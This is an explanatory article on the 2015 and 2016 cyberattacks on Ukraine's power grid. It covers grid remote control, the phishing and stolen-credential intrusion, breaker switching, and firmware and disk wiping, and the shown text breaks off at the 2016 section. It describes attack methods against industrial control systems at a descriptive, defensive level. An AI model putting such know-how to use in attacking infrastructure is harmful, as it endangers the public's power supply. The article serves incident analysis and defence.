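# The 2015 and 2016 Cyberattacks on Ukraine's Power Grid: Utilities' Own Remote Control Used to Cut Power

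## How a power grid is controlled from a distance

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control software of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, as Whitehead, Owens and colleagues recount in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (2017). On 17 December 2016, malicious software cut power at a single transmission substation near Kyiv, an attack that the industrial security company Dragos analysed in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017). Both attacks depended on remote-control equipment that grid companies install so that a few people in one room can switch distant lines and transformers.

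### Lines, substations and breakers

Power plants generate electricity, a transmission network carries it over long distances at high voltage, and a distribution network delivers it at lower voltage to homes and businesses. Separate operators usually run transmission and distribution (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues, *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, 2026). Ukraine's regional distributors are called oblenergos; Kyivoblenergo, for example, supplies the capital and the area around it. The 2015 attack hit distributors, and the 2016 attack hit the transmission network.

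Power lines meet at substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage and circuit breakers, which are large switches, connect or disconnect each line and transformer. A breaker stops the current when it is open and lets it through when closed. Dragos warns that this confuses people who work with firewalls, where "open" means that traffic can pass. Opening a breaker does no damage in itself, and operators routinely do it to take a line out of service for maintenance or to relieve a heavily loaded transformer. An attacker's command to open breakers that customers depend on looks the same as an operator's routine command.

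Breakers also open without anyone in the control room asking. A protective relay is a device in the substation that watches the current and voltage on a line, recognises a fault such as a short circuit, and trips the breaker before the fault can damage equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that such devices usually carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. (Operational technology means computers that run physical equipment, as opposed to IT, the office kind.)

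### The path of one command

An operator opens a breaker in a distant substation through a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the state of the network, including the position of its breakers. The HMI is part of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from the whole territory into one control centre and sends out commands. Distribution companies also use a distribution management system (DMS) to monitor and switch their own networks. The three Ukrainian distributors each used a different DMS, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.

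The click goes to the control server, the central computer of the SCADA system. The server turns it into a short message and sends it over the utility's link to that site, which may be cable, fibre, telephone line, radio or satellite. In some substations, including ones that the Ukrainian distributors ran, the message then passes through a small converter that translates between modern network traffic and the equipment's older serial wiring. The message ends at the remote terminal unit, or RTU, which makes the breaker open its contacts and cut power to the line.

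*Sherlock* (Wagner, Bader and colleagues, 2025) describes how an RTU reports back to the control centre in simulated grids built to test software that detects intruders. The RTU checks each command, then either carries it out and returns an acknowledgement or, if the command is invalid or impossible, returns a refusal. It sends voltages and currents every ten seconds and a breaker's position whenever it changes, so the operator's screen updates soon after the breaker has moved. Other systems rely more on polling, in which the control centre requests data from its field devices at fixed intervals. NIST gives the examples of every 5 or every 60 seconds.

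Older systems of this kind check who is giving an order only near the start of its route. An operator logs in to the workstation or the HMI application, and someone connecting from outside first logs in to the remote connection. At the Ukrainian distributors, Whitehead and colleagues report, that connection required only a user name and password, with no second proof of identity such as a code from a token. After the login, each stage passes the order along without checking who gave it. The server handles an intruder's click the same way as an operator's click on the same screen, and the converter translates whatever it receives. The RTU checks only whether the command is valid and whether the equipment can carry it out.

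That last check protects against mistakes much better than against intruders. In one simulated attack by Wagner and colleagues, modelled on the 2016 software, a compromised RTU took the place of the control centre and sent another RTU a command to open two breakers. The second RTU opened them, and a substation lost power. The simulation leaves out protective relays, but this hardly weakens the result, because relays open breakers when there is a fault and would not have held these two closed.

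### Why the equipment accepts any well-formed order

A protocol is an agreed format for messages. The simulation uses IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104 for short), which is common in Europe, while North American utilities mostly use another protocol, DNP3. A command in either one specifies a device, a switch and the position the switch should take. The original versions of both protocols include no proof of who sent the command. *Simulation of Multi-Stage Attack and Defense Mechanisms in Smart Grids* (2024) lists encryption and authentication among the things IEC 104 lacks, and Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues conclude that the equipment cannot distinguish a forged command from a genuine one.

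This design was sensible for its time. *Power Grid Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that grid networks used to be physically separate from other networks, and that engineers designed breakers, transformers and their controls mainly to be reliable. Anyone able to send a message was probably on the utility's premises. That changed once utilities connected these networks to others, but grid equipment lasts for decades, and much of the older equipment stayed in place.

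Secure versions of these protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but few utilities use them. These versions can attach a digital signature to each message so that the receiving device can verify the sender and detect tampering. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four other parts of the federal government, says that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. Owners of newer equipment often switch off its secure options to simplify integration or to stay compatible with older devices.

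The owners have reasons for not switching to secure protocols. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises what operators told CISA in interviews for an earlier guide. Upgrading a component to secure communication can cost as much as the component itself. Signing messages takes computing time, and one substation standard, IEC 61850, allows certain protection messages only three milliseconds from end to end. Some operators feared that an expired digital certificate would cause a device to discard a critical safety message. These are serious worries for people whose first duty is to keep the power on, and they partly explain why a weakness well known in the field remains.

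Signatures would have done little against the 2015 attack. A signature shows that a command came from the utility's own control system, and in 2015 the commands did come from there, because the intruders were controlling the operators' computers. Signatures are more useful against software that sends commands directly to substation equipment, as the 2016 software did, unless the intruder also has the keys.

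### Why utilities switch from a distance

Power grids are controlled remotely mainly because they consist of many small sites spread over a large area, most of which need attention only now and then. The rural network that Wagner and colleagues simulated has 96 substations for a combined load of just over 30 megavolt-amperes, roughly what a small town draws. No utility would staff each of them around the clock. With remote control, one control centre can monitor them all and switch a line as soon as its command reaches the site, without sending a crew. Unstaffed sites are now normal. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid as typically unmanned and remotely managed. Renewable generation has also increased the need for remote control, because it adds many more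 sources for operators to monitor and adjust.

Anyone who gains access to the controls can operate the same equipment from a distance. SANS and E-ISAC considered the three Ukrainian distributors especially interesting targets because their automation let someone open breakers remotely at a number of substations. Attackers could not have cut power this way at a company that had to send a crew to open each breaker. The Ukrainian distributors' crews restored power by going to the substations and operating the equipment by hand.

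A utility can run its SCADA system on a closed network with no connection to the office, and many once did. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues give three reasons for connecting the two: remote maintenance, billing and large-scale analysis of operating data. These ordinary business needs all require a path between the computers that handle email and the computers that command breakers. The usual advice is to put a buffer zone between them, so that no connection runs directly from one to the other and an infection in the office has to get through a guarded point. In practice the separation is often looser. NIST's example of a complete SCADA system has a corporate network with access to every control centre.

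While SCADA lets an operator in the control room command a substation, remote access lets an engineer or a supplier's technician reach the control room's computers or the substation's devices from somewhere else, usually to diagnose or repair a problem without travelling. With the common tools, the person connecting sees the distant computer's screen and moves its mouse, and the control system handles their commands as if they were sitting at that computer. CISA calls remote access a major weakness in OT but acknowledges that distributed infrastructure may be impossible to run without it. The danger was documented before the Ukrainian attacks. *Power Grid Cybersecurity* cites a 2014 report by the US Department of Homeland Security on an unnamed public utility, which state-backed hackers had entered through a poorly secured remote access system.

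### View, control and protection

An attacker inside a grid's control system can take three different things, and the consequences differ a good deal.

View is the operators' knowledge of the grid: which breakers are open, what the voltages are, where a line has failed. An attacker can take it away by cutting the communication links or by wiping the computers behind the screens, but this does not itself stop the current. In March 2019 an attack made the firewalls of sPower, an American renewable energy company, reboot continually, causing communication outages over more than twelve hours. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues describe the result as a 500-megawatt "blind spot" across three states, though no customer lost power. NIST describes a more harmful hypothetical case, in which the failure of a SCADA radio network forces a large generator offline, which unbalances the grid and sets off a chain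 of further failures. An attacker can also leave the screens running but falsify what they show. In another of the *Sherlock* simulations, the intruder gradually turned down a generator while sending the control centre made-up readings that continued the earlier trend, which hid the local effect.

Control is the ability to send commands to the grid's equipment. If operators lose it, the equipment stays in its last position and the grid keeps running until something needs switching. In December 2025, attackers destroyed the remote controls at about thirty Polish wind and solar farms, and the farms went on generating. An attacker who gains control, however, can open breakers and cut power. SANS and E-ISAC attribute the 2015 outage to the intruders' direct use of the control system, although press accounts had blamed the malicious software found in the companies' computers. The intruders also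 wiped computers, which left operators unable to monitor the grid, but this only delayed the repair.

Relays protect the grid's equipment by detecting faults and triggering breakers to isolate them. Disabling a relay has no visible effect at first, because it does nothing until there is a fault. When a fault does occur, the breaker may stay closed, and current far above the normal level can then flow through transformers and lines. NIST lists interference with protection systems among the possible results of an attack because it endangers equipment that is costly and hard to replace. An outage caused by opened breakers can end within hours, as it did in 2015, but a destroyed transformer has to be replaced. Although relays operate independently, some communicate directly with the control server. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues warn that an intruder with stolen administrator credentials can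 change the settings of such devices or disable protection altogether. The software used in the 2016 attack included a component aimed at relays.

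## March to December 2015: how the intruders reached the control rooms

The people who opened the breakers on 23 December 2015 had probably been inside the distributors' networks for more than six months. They got in through office email, collected passwords, and used the companies' own remote-access connections to reach the control rooms. Investigators agree on that outline but are less sure of the individual steps. In particular, the US government's public account, ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), leaves open what part was played by BlackEnergy 3, a malicious program found on the companies' computers. (ICS-CERT was the government's response team for industrial control systems.)

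### Emails to office staff

In March 2015, employees of the distributors began to receive emails that looked like official letters from Ukraine's energy ministry. Each had a Word or Excel file attached. Opening the file brought up a request to enable macros, the small programs that office documents can contain, and agreeing installed BlackEnergy 3. Whitehead and colleagues report that numerous employees agreed. The senders had found the employees' addresses publicly online, according to a spokeswoman quoted in Claims Journal's *Ukraine Power Grid Hack Was Sophisticated* (2016). More rounds of emails followed, including one email in the summer, while Ukraine was fighting pro-Russian separatists in the east, with the subject line "Mobilization", according to Sobczak and Behr's *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (2016).

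BlackEnergy is a remote access trojan, a program that contacts the attackers' server and lets them control the infected computer from there. They can add components that record keystrokes, collect stored passwords or map the network. *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), a reconstruction of the attack by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, traces the name to a 2007 tool for flooding websites with traffic. That early version has little in common with the later ones, according to *BlackEnergy* (2016), a paper on the malware.

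The distributors were a small part of a larger campaign. Booz Allen Hamilton lists ten related attacks between May 2014 and January 2016, on railways, regional governments, archives, broadcasters and a mining company as well as the power sector. In March 2015 the intruders sent the same Excel file to television stations and, a few weeks later, to electricity companies in western Ukraine. The range of targets makes the intruders' original purpose hard to determine. SANS and E-ISAC consider it unknown whether they sought access in order to attack the grid or thought of attacking it once they were inside.

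The starting date is also debatable. Prykarpattyaoblenergo, one of the two western distributors, received a malicious file by email on 12 May 2014, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the groundwork for the attack to that month. But the December intruders may not have got in through that email. Ukraine's deputy energy minister cited only evidence that they had been collecting information for at least six months, which fits a start in spring 2015 just as well. However, Booz Allen Hamilton reports that attackers had adapted some 2015 copies of BlackEnergy to work with particular proxy servers, the machines through which an organisation's computers reach the internet. They therefore already knew something about their targets' networks, which supports the case for earlier reconnaissance.

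### Passwords and directory servers

Infected office computers gave the intruders little control over the power grid, so they needed to log in as people with more rights than the average office worker. In April they installed additional backdoors, programs that gave them other ways back in. Over the following months they explored the office networks and looked for passwords.

The most valuable machines the intruders reached were the directory servers, which hold the accounts of everyone in a company and control who may log in and what each user may do. Someone who controls a directory server can steal many people's credentials at once or create new users. In at least one company, the intruders created accounts and gave them privileges, according to a longer version of *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (March 2016) that ICS-CERT circulated to infrastructure owners.

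How the intruders obtained the existing passwords is much less clear. At Prykarpattyaoblenergo they compromised the directory server and may have worked out the passwords on it by trying very large numbers of combinations. At Kyivoblenergo they intercepted passwords by a method that investigators could not identify. SANS and E-ISAC think that BlackEnergy recorded employees' keystrokes, and Booz Allen Hamilton also considers its password-stealing components the likely means. But Whitehead and colleagues report no sign of the password-stealing component in the companies' networks. The evidence that BlackEnergy stole the passwords is fairly weak, because it rests mostly on the program's capabilities.

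Once the intruders had working accounts, they had little need for BlackEnergy. SANS and E-ISAC judge that the intruders moved quickly to the companies' ordinary remote-access tools. Antivirus software may detect a trojan, but a login with a valid username and password looks like an employee's. Booz Allen Hamilton adds that because the intruders had several ways in, they could lose any one of them and still have access.

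### From the office to the control network

The distributors had put firewalls between their office and control networks. Whitehead and colleagues found the firewall rules badly configured, but even good rules would have had to let authorised remote users through. Those users connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that joins a computer to a network as if it were on site. The VPN required only a name and a password, so anyone with stolen credentials could log in. Booz Allen Hamilton regards this password-only remote access as the biggest failure in the companies' defences.

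The intruders prepared two ways of sending commands inside the control network. The first was to use the remote administration software already installed on operators' workstations. The second was to run the distribution management system's client program on a remote computer and send commands over the VPN directly to the system's server, without using an operator's workstation. Before the attack, they had compromised operator screens at at least 17 local dispatch centres, which together controlled more than 50 substations.

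### What they had to learn

SANS uses a two-stage model to explain why getting this far does not yet amount to an attack on a power grid. Michael Assante and Robert M. Lee published it in 2015 as the "ICS Cyber Kill Chain", adapting a model that Lockheed Martin analysts had developed for ordinary network intrusions. In Stage 1, the break-in, the intruder researches the target, delivers a malicious file, secures lasting access and gathers information. In Stage 2, the intruder develops an attack for the particular equipment found there, tests it, puts it in place and carries it out. An intruder who skips Stage 2 may well break something but will struggle to produce a chosen physical effect reliably.

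The three distributors each used a different distribution management system, so the intruders had three sets of screens and controls to learn. They seem to have learned them on the systems themselves, using the same functions as the operators. They could do some of the groundwork without breaking in, because suppliers had published detailed lists of the remote terminal units in use. Booz Allen Hamilton doubts that the intruders scanned the control networks with BlackEnergy's tools, since active probing can make industrial devices fail. Access to the operators' screens and the management system was probably enough to find the equipment connected to them.

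The intruders also studied the converters in the substations. They prepared a corrupt version of the converters' firmware, the built-in software that makes a device work, so that they could disable the converters after opening the breakers. On the day of the attack, they sent the same firmware to several sites within a short time, so SANS and E-ISAC infer that they had written it beforehand. SANS and E-ISAC also have "high confidence" that the intruders had tested it, probably on their own equipment. They infer this from how smoothly the attack ran, since tests on the attackers' premises would leave no trace in Ukraine.

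Third, the intruders studied the backup power. Uninterruptible power supplies are battery units that keep servers and telephones running when the mains fail. At some of the companies, these units were on the network and had a management page where an authorised user could schedule a shutdown. An intruder who found that page could schedule the units to shut down during a blackout, so that the distributor's own computers and phones lost power too.

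As their last preparation, the intruders distributed KillDisk, malware that erases data. Booz Allen Hamilton thinks they left it in a shared folder and used the directory server to make other computers fetch it. The firm infers this from an attack on Ukrainian broadcasters two months earlier, in which attackers spread KillDisk the same way.

### An attack without an observed exploit

SANS and E-ISAC report observing no exploit code in the incident. Exploit code uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended. The intruders instead used functions that were already available: macros, user accounts, the VPN, remote administration and the operators' own controls. Installing security updates promptly, the standard advice to any organisation, would therefore have done little to stop them.

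The intruders may have been capable of more advanced methods. Booz Allen Hamilton reports that in August 2014 the wider campaign used a previously unknown flaw in PowerPoint against regional governments. The intruders did not need such a flaw at the distributors, because people there clicked "enable" and the VPN required only a single password.

The converters may be an exception. ICS-CERT could not establish how the intruders replaced the firmware, but noted that both affected models let authorised users update it remotely, so stolen passwords might have been enough. In *How DHS fell silent when a hack threatened the U.S. power grid* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016), Lee, who co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC analysis, later said that the attackers had certainly used a vulnerability in one of the models. If the vulnerability was just that the device accepted new firmware without checking where it came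 from, the two accounts differ only over what counts as an exploit.

### How good the evidence is

It is well established that a cyberattack caused the outage. About a dozen American officials and specialists visited Ukraine from 25 to 29 January 2016, where they interviewed staff and managers at six organisations and saw phone video of the attack. On 27 January, during their visit, the intelligence office of the US Department of Homeland Security wrote that it could not confirm a cyber cause. Its assessment drew on views from a meeting on 4 January, and ICS-CERT's findings soon superseded it.

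ICS-CERT acknowledged that its team "was not able to independently review technical evidence" and relied on what company personnel reported, supported by documents. All three distributors told the team that they had found BlackEnergy on their networks, but that does not show that the intruders used it to reach the breakers. In its public alert of February 2016, ICS-CERT called the malware's role unknown. In the March version, it considered it probable that the malicious emails and the attack were connected, but still found no definitive link between BlackEnergy and the outage. CISA still carries the February wording on its website.

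SANS and E-ISAC rated the claim of a cyberattack 5 out of 5, "confirmed", and the amount of technical information 4 out of 5, citing malware samples, some control-system logs and interviews with operators. They lacked recordings of network traffic during the attack, which could have shown exactly what passed between the intruders and the equipment. Booz Allen Hamilton says the distributors kept extensive logs, while Whitehead and colleagues say there were too few detailed logs to reconstruct events. Both may be right, because companies rarely publish their internal logs, and SANS staff saw some technical data privately.

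The main accounts also corroborate each other less than they first appear to. README's *Documents reveal depth of anxiety over possible Russian cyberattacks on U.S. grid* reports that SANS was represented on the American fact-finding trip, although SANS describes its investigation as separate. Whitehead and colleagues, Booz Allen Hamilton and Idaho National Laboratory all drew heavily on the published accounts. The use of valid login accounts and remote access is well supported, since staff at several companies described it and operators watched it happen. The intruders probably got in by phishing, and it is a reasonable guess that BlackEnergy supplied the passwords.

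Both versions of the ICS-CERT alert describe the campaign's additional victims as three organisations, "some from other critical infrastructure sectors", so they cannot all have been electricity distributors. Whitehead and colleagues nevertheless cite ICS-CERT when they write that the campaign hit six oblenergos, three of which escaped without an outage. Sobczak and Behr likewise mention at least three other energy companies, and write that these companies stopped the hackers from doing physical damage. ICS-CERT reports only that the three organisations suffered no operational impact, which leaves open whether the intruders ever tried to cause one.

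### Where someone could have noticed

Booz Allen Hamilton calls every step of the intrusion a missed opportunity for the defenders. Taken together, the investigators point to these:

- The emails had forged senders and attachments that asked for macros. Antivirus software was an unreliable safeguard: 16 of 52 products recognised the malicious file from May 2014, according to Idaho National Laboratory.
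- Infected office computers made regular connections to unfamiliar servers outside the company.
- The intruders' exploration of the office networks produced unusual traffic between computers.
- New accounts with special privileges appeared in one company's directory. ICS-CERT believes that monitoring would have alerted administrators to these weeks before the attack.
- Several VPN connections took place at abnormal times, as Lee points out in Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack*.
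- Traffic on a control network is mostly static and predictable, so an intruder learning his way around one should stand out more than in an office.

Idaho National Laboratory counts 48 observable signs before operators saw their cursors move, and rates 34 of them as easier to perceive. However, the laboratory worked from public reports and listed what staff might have been able to see rather than what their systems recorded. Some of the signs arose only on the afternoon of the attack. Hindsight also makes each sign look clearer than it would have been among the daily traffic of a working company.

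Only one of the six organisations that ICS-CERT visited monitored its control network in the way the agency recommended. That organisation kept its power systems running normally, but two others without such monitoring also escaped disruption, so the monitoring may not be the reason.

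## 23 December 2015: opening the breakers and obstructing repair

About half an hour before they began opening breakers, the intruders logged in to the backup battery units at one distributor and scheduled its main data centre to lose power several hours later, according to ICS-CERT. Whitehead and colleagues identify the company as Kyivoblenergo. The other two distributors, both in western Ukraine, were Prykarpattyaoblenergo, which supplies the Ivano-Frankivsk region, and Chernivtsioblenergo, which supplies the neighbouring Chernivtsi region.

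### The afternoon by the clock

The switching lasted about an hour. Whitehead and colleagues put the main events at these local times:

- 3:30 p.m.: the first breaker opens at the first company.
- 3:31 p.m.: the attack on the second company begins.
- About 4:00 p.m.: the attack on the third company begins.
- 4:10 p.m.: staff at one company disable an administrator account on the operator screens, and the intruders continue from another.
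- About 4:30 p.m.: the switching ends.

The three attacks began within little more than half an hour, but which company was hit first is uncertain. Idaho National Laboratory puts Chernivtsioblenergo at about 3:30, Kyivoblenergo at 3:35 and Prykarpattyaoblenergo at 4:06. Sobczak and Behr write that the lights went out at 3:30 in parts of the city of Ivano-Frankivsk, which would put Prykarpattyaoblenergo first. SANS and E-ISAC also give 3:35 for Kyivoblenergo. The gap between 3:31 and 3:35 may only reflect whether the time was taken from the first command or from the first substation lost.

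At the western companies, operators saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open breakers. Their mice and keyboards had stopped working, so they could only watch, and one of them filmed it. Idaho National Laboratory concludes that at Kyivoblenergo the intruders instead used a management-system client on a computer of their own. ICS-CERT reports that the intruders opened most breakers from hijacked workstations and only some through such a client. These accounts are a little hard to reconcile, because about half of the affected substations were Kyivoblenergo's. The intruders may have used both methods there, or opened more breakers per substation in the west.

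The operators had few ways to stop the intruders. When staff disabled the administrator account at 4:10, the intruders switched to a second one and kept opening breakers. They had spent months collecting accounts, so disabling them one by one was a slow defence. The staff then shut down the entire SCADA system and finally the VPN. Shutting down SCADA stopped the intruders, but it also left the operators without the system they used to monitor the grid and close breakers. One company, possibly the same one, turned off remote access, but only in time to save a single substation.

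Neither Whitehead and colleagues nor Idaho National Laboratory names the company that acted at 4:10. If it was Prykarpattyaoblenergo, its staff reacted within about ten minutes. If it was either of the others, the attack there had been going on for more than half an hour. A quick response might not have helped much, because the intruders needed only 20 to 30 minutes to cause the outage at Prykarpattyaoblenergo.

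### A team working by hand

ICS-CERT attributes the switching to "multiple external humans". The evidence that people did it by hand comes mostly from the operators and their video. Whitehead and colleagues found no sign of automation and report that the cursors moved across the screens as they do when a person uses a mouse. A program written to open breakers would not have needed to move a cursor.

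The intruders did so much at once that one person could hardly have done it all. Idaho National Laboratory's count of at least 57 substations in about 60 minutes is roughly one a minute, a pace that one practised person could perhaps keep up on a single familiar system. But the intruders were working across at least 17 local dispatch centres in three companies, each with a different management system. They opened breakers at separate sites within minutes of each other, and SANS and E-ISAC believe they were sending corrupt firmware to the substations at the same time. None of the investigators estimates how many people took part.

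There may be more direct evidence of coordination, but it is weak. According to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine suspects Russia is behind cyberattacks on its power grid*, Ukraine's energy ministry found that the hackers had used a Russian internet provider to call one another during the attack. Booz Allen Hamilton also mentions a Russian provider and calls from Russia, but says the calls were the flood that jammed a call centre, so IBTimes UK may have misunderstood the ministry. In July 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers in a note added to ICS-CERT's public alert.

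### Why malware did not cause the outage

SANS and E-ISAC class the intruders' use of the companies' own control systems to open breakers as the primary attack. They class the shutdown of backup power and the flood of phone calls as supporting attacks, and the wiped computers and corrupted firmware as amplifying ones. By their analysis, a grid company hit by all the supporting and amplifying attacks, but not the primary one, could have kept its customers supplied.

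Many accounts still attribute the outages to the malware. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a guide to international cyber law from a NATO-accredited research centre, states that KillDisk wiped hard drives and stopped computers from restarting, "ultimately leading to the power outages". The one technical detail that supports this theory is that, on Windows computers, KillDisk deleted a process connected with the substation converters. Commands to the breakers passed through the converters, so it might seem that interfering with them could have cut the power.

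SANS and E-ISAC reply that neither KillDisk nor BlackEnergy contained the components needed to cause an outage. KillDisk is a wiper, and if it had run first, the breakers would have stayed closed. All three companies also told ICS-CERT that KillDisk ran at the end of the attack, when the breakers were already open. ICS-CERT thinks that BlackEnergy, if it played any part, was most likely used to prepare the attack, and that any other remote access trojan would have worked as well.

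Application whitelisting, a commonly recommended defense, allows a computer to run only approved programs. ICS-CERT argues that it would have stopped KillDisk and so limited the damage. SANS and E-ISAC point out that it would not have stopped the intruders from opening the breakers, because they used approved remote-access tools and, in at least one case, worked from a computer outside the company's control. Whitelisting could therefore have saved many of the computers, but customers would still have lost power.

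### What delayed the repair

If a breaker opens by mistake, an operator can normally close it again from the control room. The intruders' other actions were meant to prevent this and to disrupt the ways a company copes when remote control fails.

The most damaging of these actions was overwriting the firmware of the substations' converters, which blocked commands to the breakers and readings from them. SANS and E-ISAC call this "blowing the bridges", since operators who regained their workstations still could not reach the equipment beyond the converters. The intruders had to open the breakers at a site first, because their own commands travelled through the same converters. ICS-CERT reports that they also corrupted some network routers. Neither field technicians nor the manufacturer could restore the overwritten devices, so the companies had to replace them.

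Idaho National Laboratory counts at least 16 substations, out of a total of 57, that lost remote control because of dead converters. At the rest, operators lost remote control because the intruders had taken over their workstations and because the operators then shut down SCADA to get the intruders out.

KillDisk attacked computers in the offices and control rooms. It erased selected files and corrupted the master boot record, which a computer reads first when it starts, so the machine could not restart. The intruders used it only on some machines. ICS-CERT lists servers and the computers of managers, human resources and finance staff, and control-system operators. Operators whose machines it hit lost their view of the grid. On some computers KillDisk only deleted logs, which did not prolong the outage but left investigators with less evidence. In at least one substation, it also overwrote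 the card that ran a remote terminal unit's small local screen, and the manufacturer could not repair that card either.

In several cases the intruders also changed the passwords to key systems, which locked staff out of machines that still worked during the recovery.

The scheduled shutdowns of backup power hit the data centre at Kyivoblenergo and, according to Whitehead and colleagues, the internal telephone exchange at Prykarpattyaoblenergo. At the data centre, the power cut would have turned the servers off and made them restart afterwards, and ICS-CERT notes that KillDisk took full effect after a restart. ICS-CERT, which does not name the company that lost its telephone exchange, says the loss cut off all internal communications with regional offices and substations. Shutting down the exchange was probably the cleverest of the supporting attacks, because a company that has lost remote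 control has to tell people at distant sites what to do.

The intruders also jammed at least one call centre with thousands of automated calls. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Kyivoblenergo's call centre was out of action for three hours, and Whitehead and colleagues add that the company at first recorded the problem as a technical failure. It is unclear how many companies were affected. ICS-CERT heard of one case, while Whitehead and colleagues name both Kyivoblenergo and Prykarpattyaoblenergo. The Indian broadcaster NDTV, reporting on an early SANS analysis, mentions only Prykarpattyaoblenergo.

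The purpose of the calls is debatable. SANS and E-ISAC first thought the intruders wanted to keep customers from reporting the extent of the outage. After reviewing the evidence, they considered it more likely that the calls were meant to frustrate customers, who could not get through to find out what was going on. Kyivoblenergo said publicly that the calls had slowed its response. With its screens down, the company relied on customers to report which places had no power, but they could not get through.

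It is hard to say how much each of these actions delayed the repair. Wiping a finance department's computers can disrupt its work for weeks, but it doesn't keep breakers open. The attacks on the converters and telephones hindered the repair most directly, but nobody has published an estimate of the delay they caused.

### Getting the power back

The companies stopped trying to recover remote control and switched to manual operation, sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Booz Allen Hamilton places the start of the attack shortly before sunset, so the crews must have done most of this work in the dark. All customers had power again within about six hours.

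Power was restored quickly, even though the intruders had done much to prevent it, partly because the grid itself was largely intact. Idaho National Laboratory names converters and hard drives as the main things destroyed, and crews can close breakers on site without either. The companies had no plan for an attack of this kind, but their staff had long experience of running the network by hand, which both ICS-CERT and Booz Allen Hamilton credit for the fast recovery.

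Restoring remote control took far longer. ICS-CERT wrote in its update of 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, that all three companies "continue to run under constrained operations". According to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely more than two months after the attack and were working them by hand.

ICS-CERT's March statement may describe the situation several weeks earlier, because the agency had said much the same in February and the American team had interviewed the companies in late January. Neither organisation reports when normal operation resumed. The best-supported estimate is that the companies worked under constraints for at least two months, but the full length is unknown.

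ICS-CERT does not explain what it meant by "constrained", but the ruined converters were obviously part of it. The companies had to obtain and install new devices at each site, and until then someone had to be there for every switching operation. They may also have hesitated to reconnect their control systems before they were sure the intruders had gone.

### How large the outage was

The published figures conflict, though some of the conflicts disappear on a closer look.

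SANS and E-ISAC write that the attack took at least 27 substations offline across the three companies, and add with medium confidence that this number is too low. It must be, because they also report that the intruders disconnected 30 substations at Kyivoblenergo alone, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts. ICS-CERT counts more than 50 substations where the intruders operated breakers, and Idaho National Laboratory counts at least 57. Subtracting Kyivoblenergo's 30 from 57 leaves 27, so the lower figure may have started as a count for the two western companies that somebody mistook for the total, but no investigator confirms this. "More than 50" is the safest figure.

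The length of the outage varied by place. The attackers disconnected 30 Kyivoblenergo substations for three hours, while NDTV reports a six-hour outage at Prykarpattyaoblenergo. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* also gives six hours as the longest outage in any area, though its title is mistaken, since none of the three companies is in the east.

The usual figure for customers who lost power is 225,000, though some accounts give 230,000. These customers were households and businesses, so more people than that were affected. Early reports gave a figure of 80,000 customers because they covered only one company. SANS and E-ISAC trace that figure to Kyivoblenergo's notice to its customers, whereas NDTV gives it as the figure for Prykarpattyaoblenergo.

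The widest gap is in the amount of electricity that customers went without. Whitehead and colleagues report a loss of more than 130 megawatts (MW) of load, meaning the power that the disconnected customers were drawing. Multiplying load by time gives energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). If all 130 MW had been missing for the full six hours, the total would be

130 MW × 6 h = 780 MWh.

Yet a figure often quoted for the whole attack is 73 MWh, less than a tenth of that. It comes from Ukraine's energy ministry, which on 12 February 2016 put the undelivered electricity at up to 73 MWh, or 0.015% of the country's daily consumption. At a load of 130 MW, an outage would reach that total in 34 minutes.

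Part of the gap arises because 780 MWh is an upper limit. The intruders opened the breakers over an hour, and crews reclosed them one substation at a time. If the load had returned at a steady rate over six hours, the loss would have been 390 MWh, half the upper limit. If the average customer had waited two hours, it would have been 260 MWh.

That still leaves a large difference. The commonly quoted range for the outage is one to six hours, and even if every customer had got power back after one hour, a load of 130 MW would mean 130 MWh undelivered. So the load, the shortest outage and the ministry's total cannot all be right, at least not if they describe the same customers. There are several possible explanations:

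- The 130 MW may be the sum of what the affected substations normally carried, including customers whom the companies soon supplied by another line.
- The ministry may have counted only some of the substations or one of the companies, although the figure usually appears as a total for all three.
- The ministry may have worked from estimates of consumption that were too low.

A rough calculation supports the higher load. A load of 130 MW spread over 225,000 customers is about 580 watts each, which is reasonable for a mixture of homes and businesses on a December evening. If the 73 MWh figure were right and the average outage lasted three hours, each customer would have drawn only about 110 watts. The true loss was therefore probably a few hundred megawatt-hours, but nobody has published the hourly data for each substation needed to confirm this.

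Both figures are small on a national scale. The ministry's percentage implies that Ukraine used about 487,000 MWh a day, and even 780 MWh would be 0.16% of that. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the country's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a very small share of consumers, but they expect that the three companies would rate it as high or critical.

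## December 2016: software that switched off a Kyiv substation

Just before midnight on Saturday 17 December 2016, the Pivnichna ("North") substation outside Kyiv lost power, cutting electricity to northern districts of the capital for a little over an hour. The substation belongs to Ukrenergo, the national company that runs Ukraine's transmission network. By nearly every account, software opened the breakers, whereas in 2015 people had opened them with a mouse. ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, published an analysis of the software in June 2017 and named it Industroyer. Dragos, which ESET had alerted four days before publishing, calls it CrashOverride.

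### The outage and the recovery

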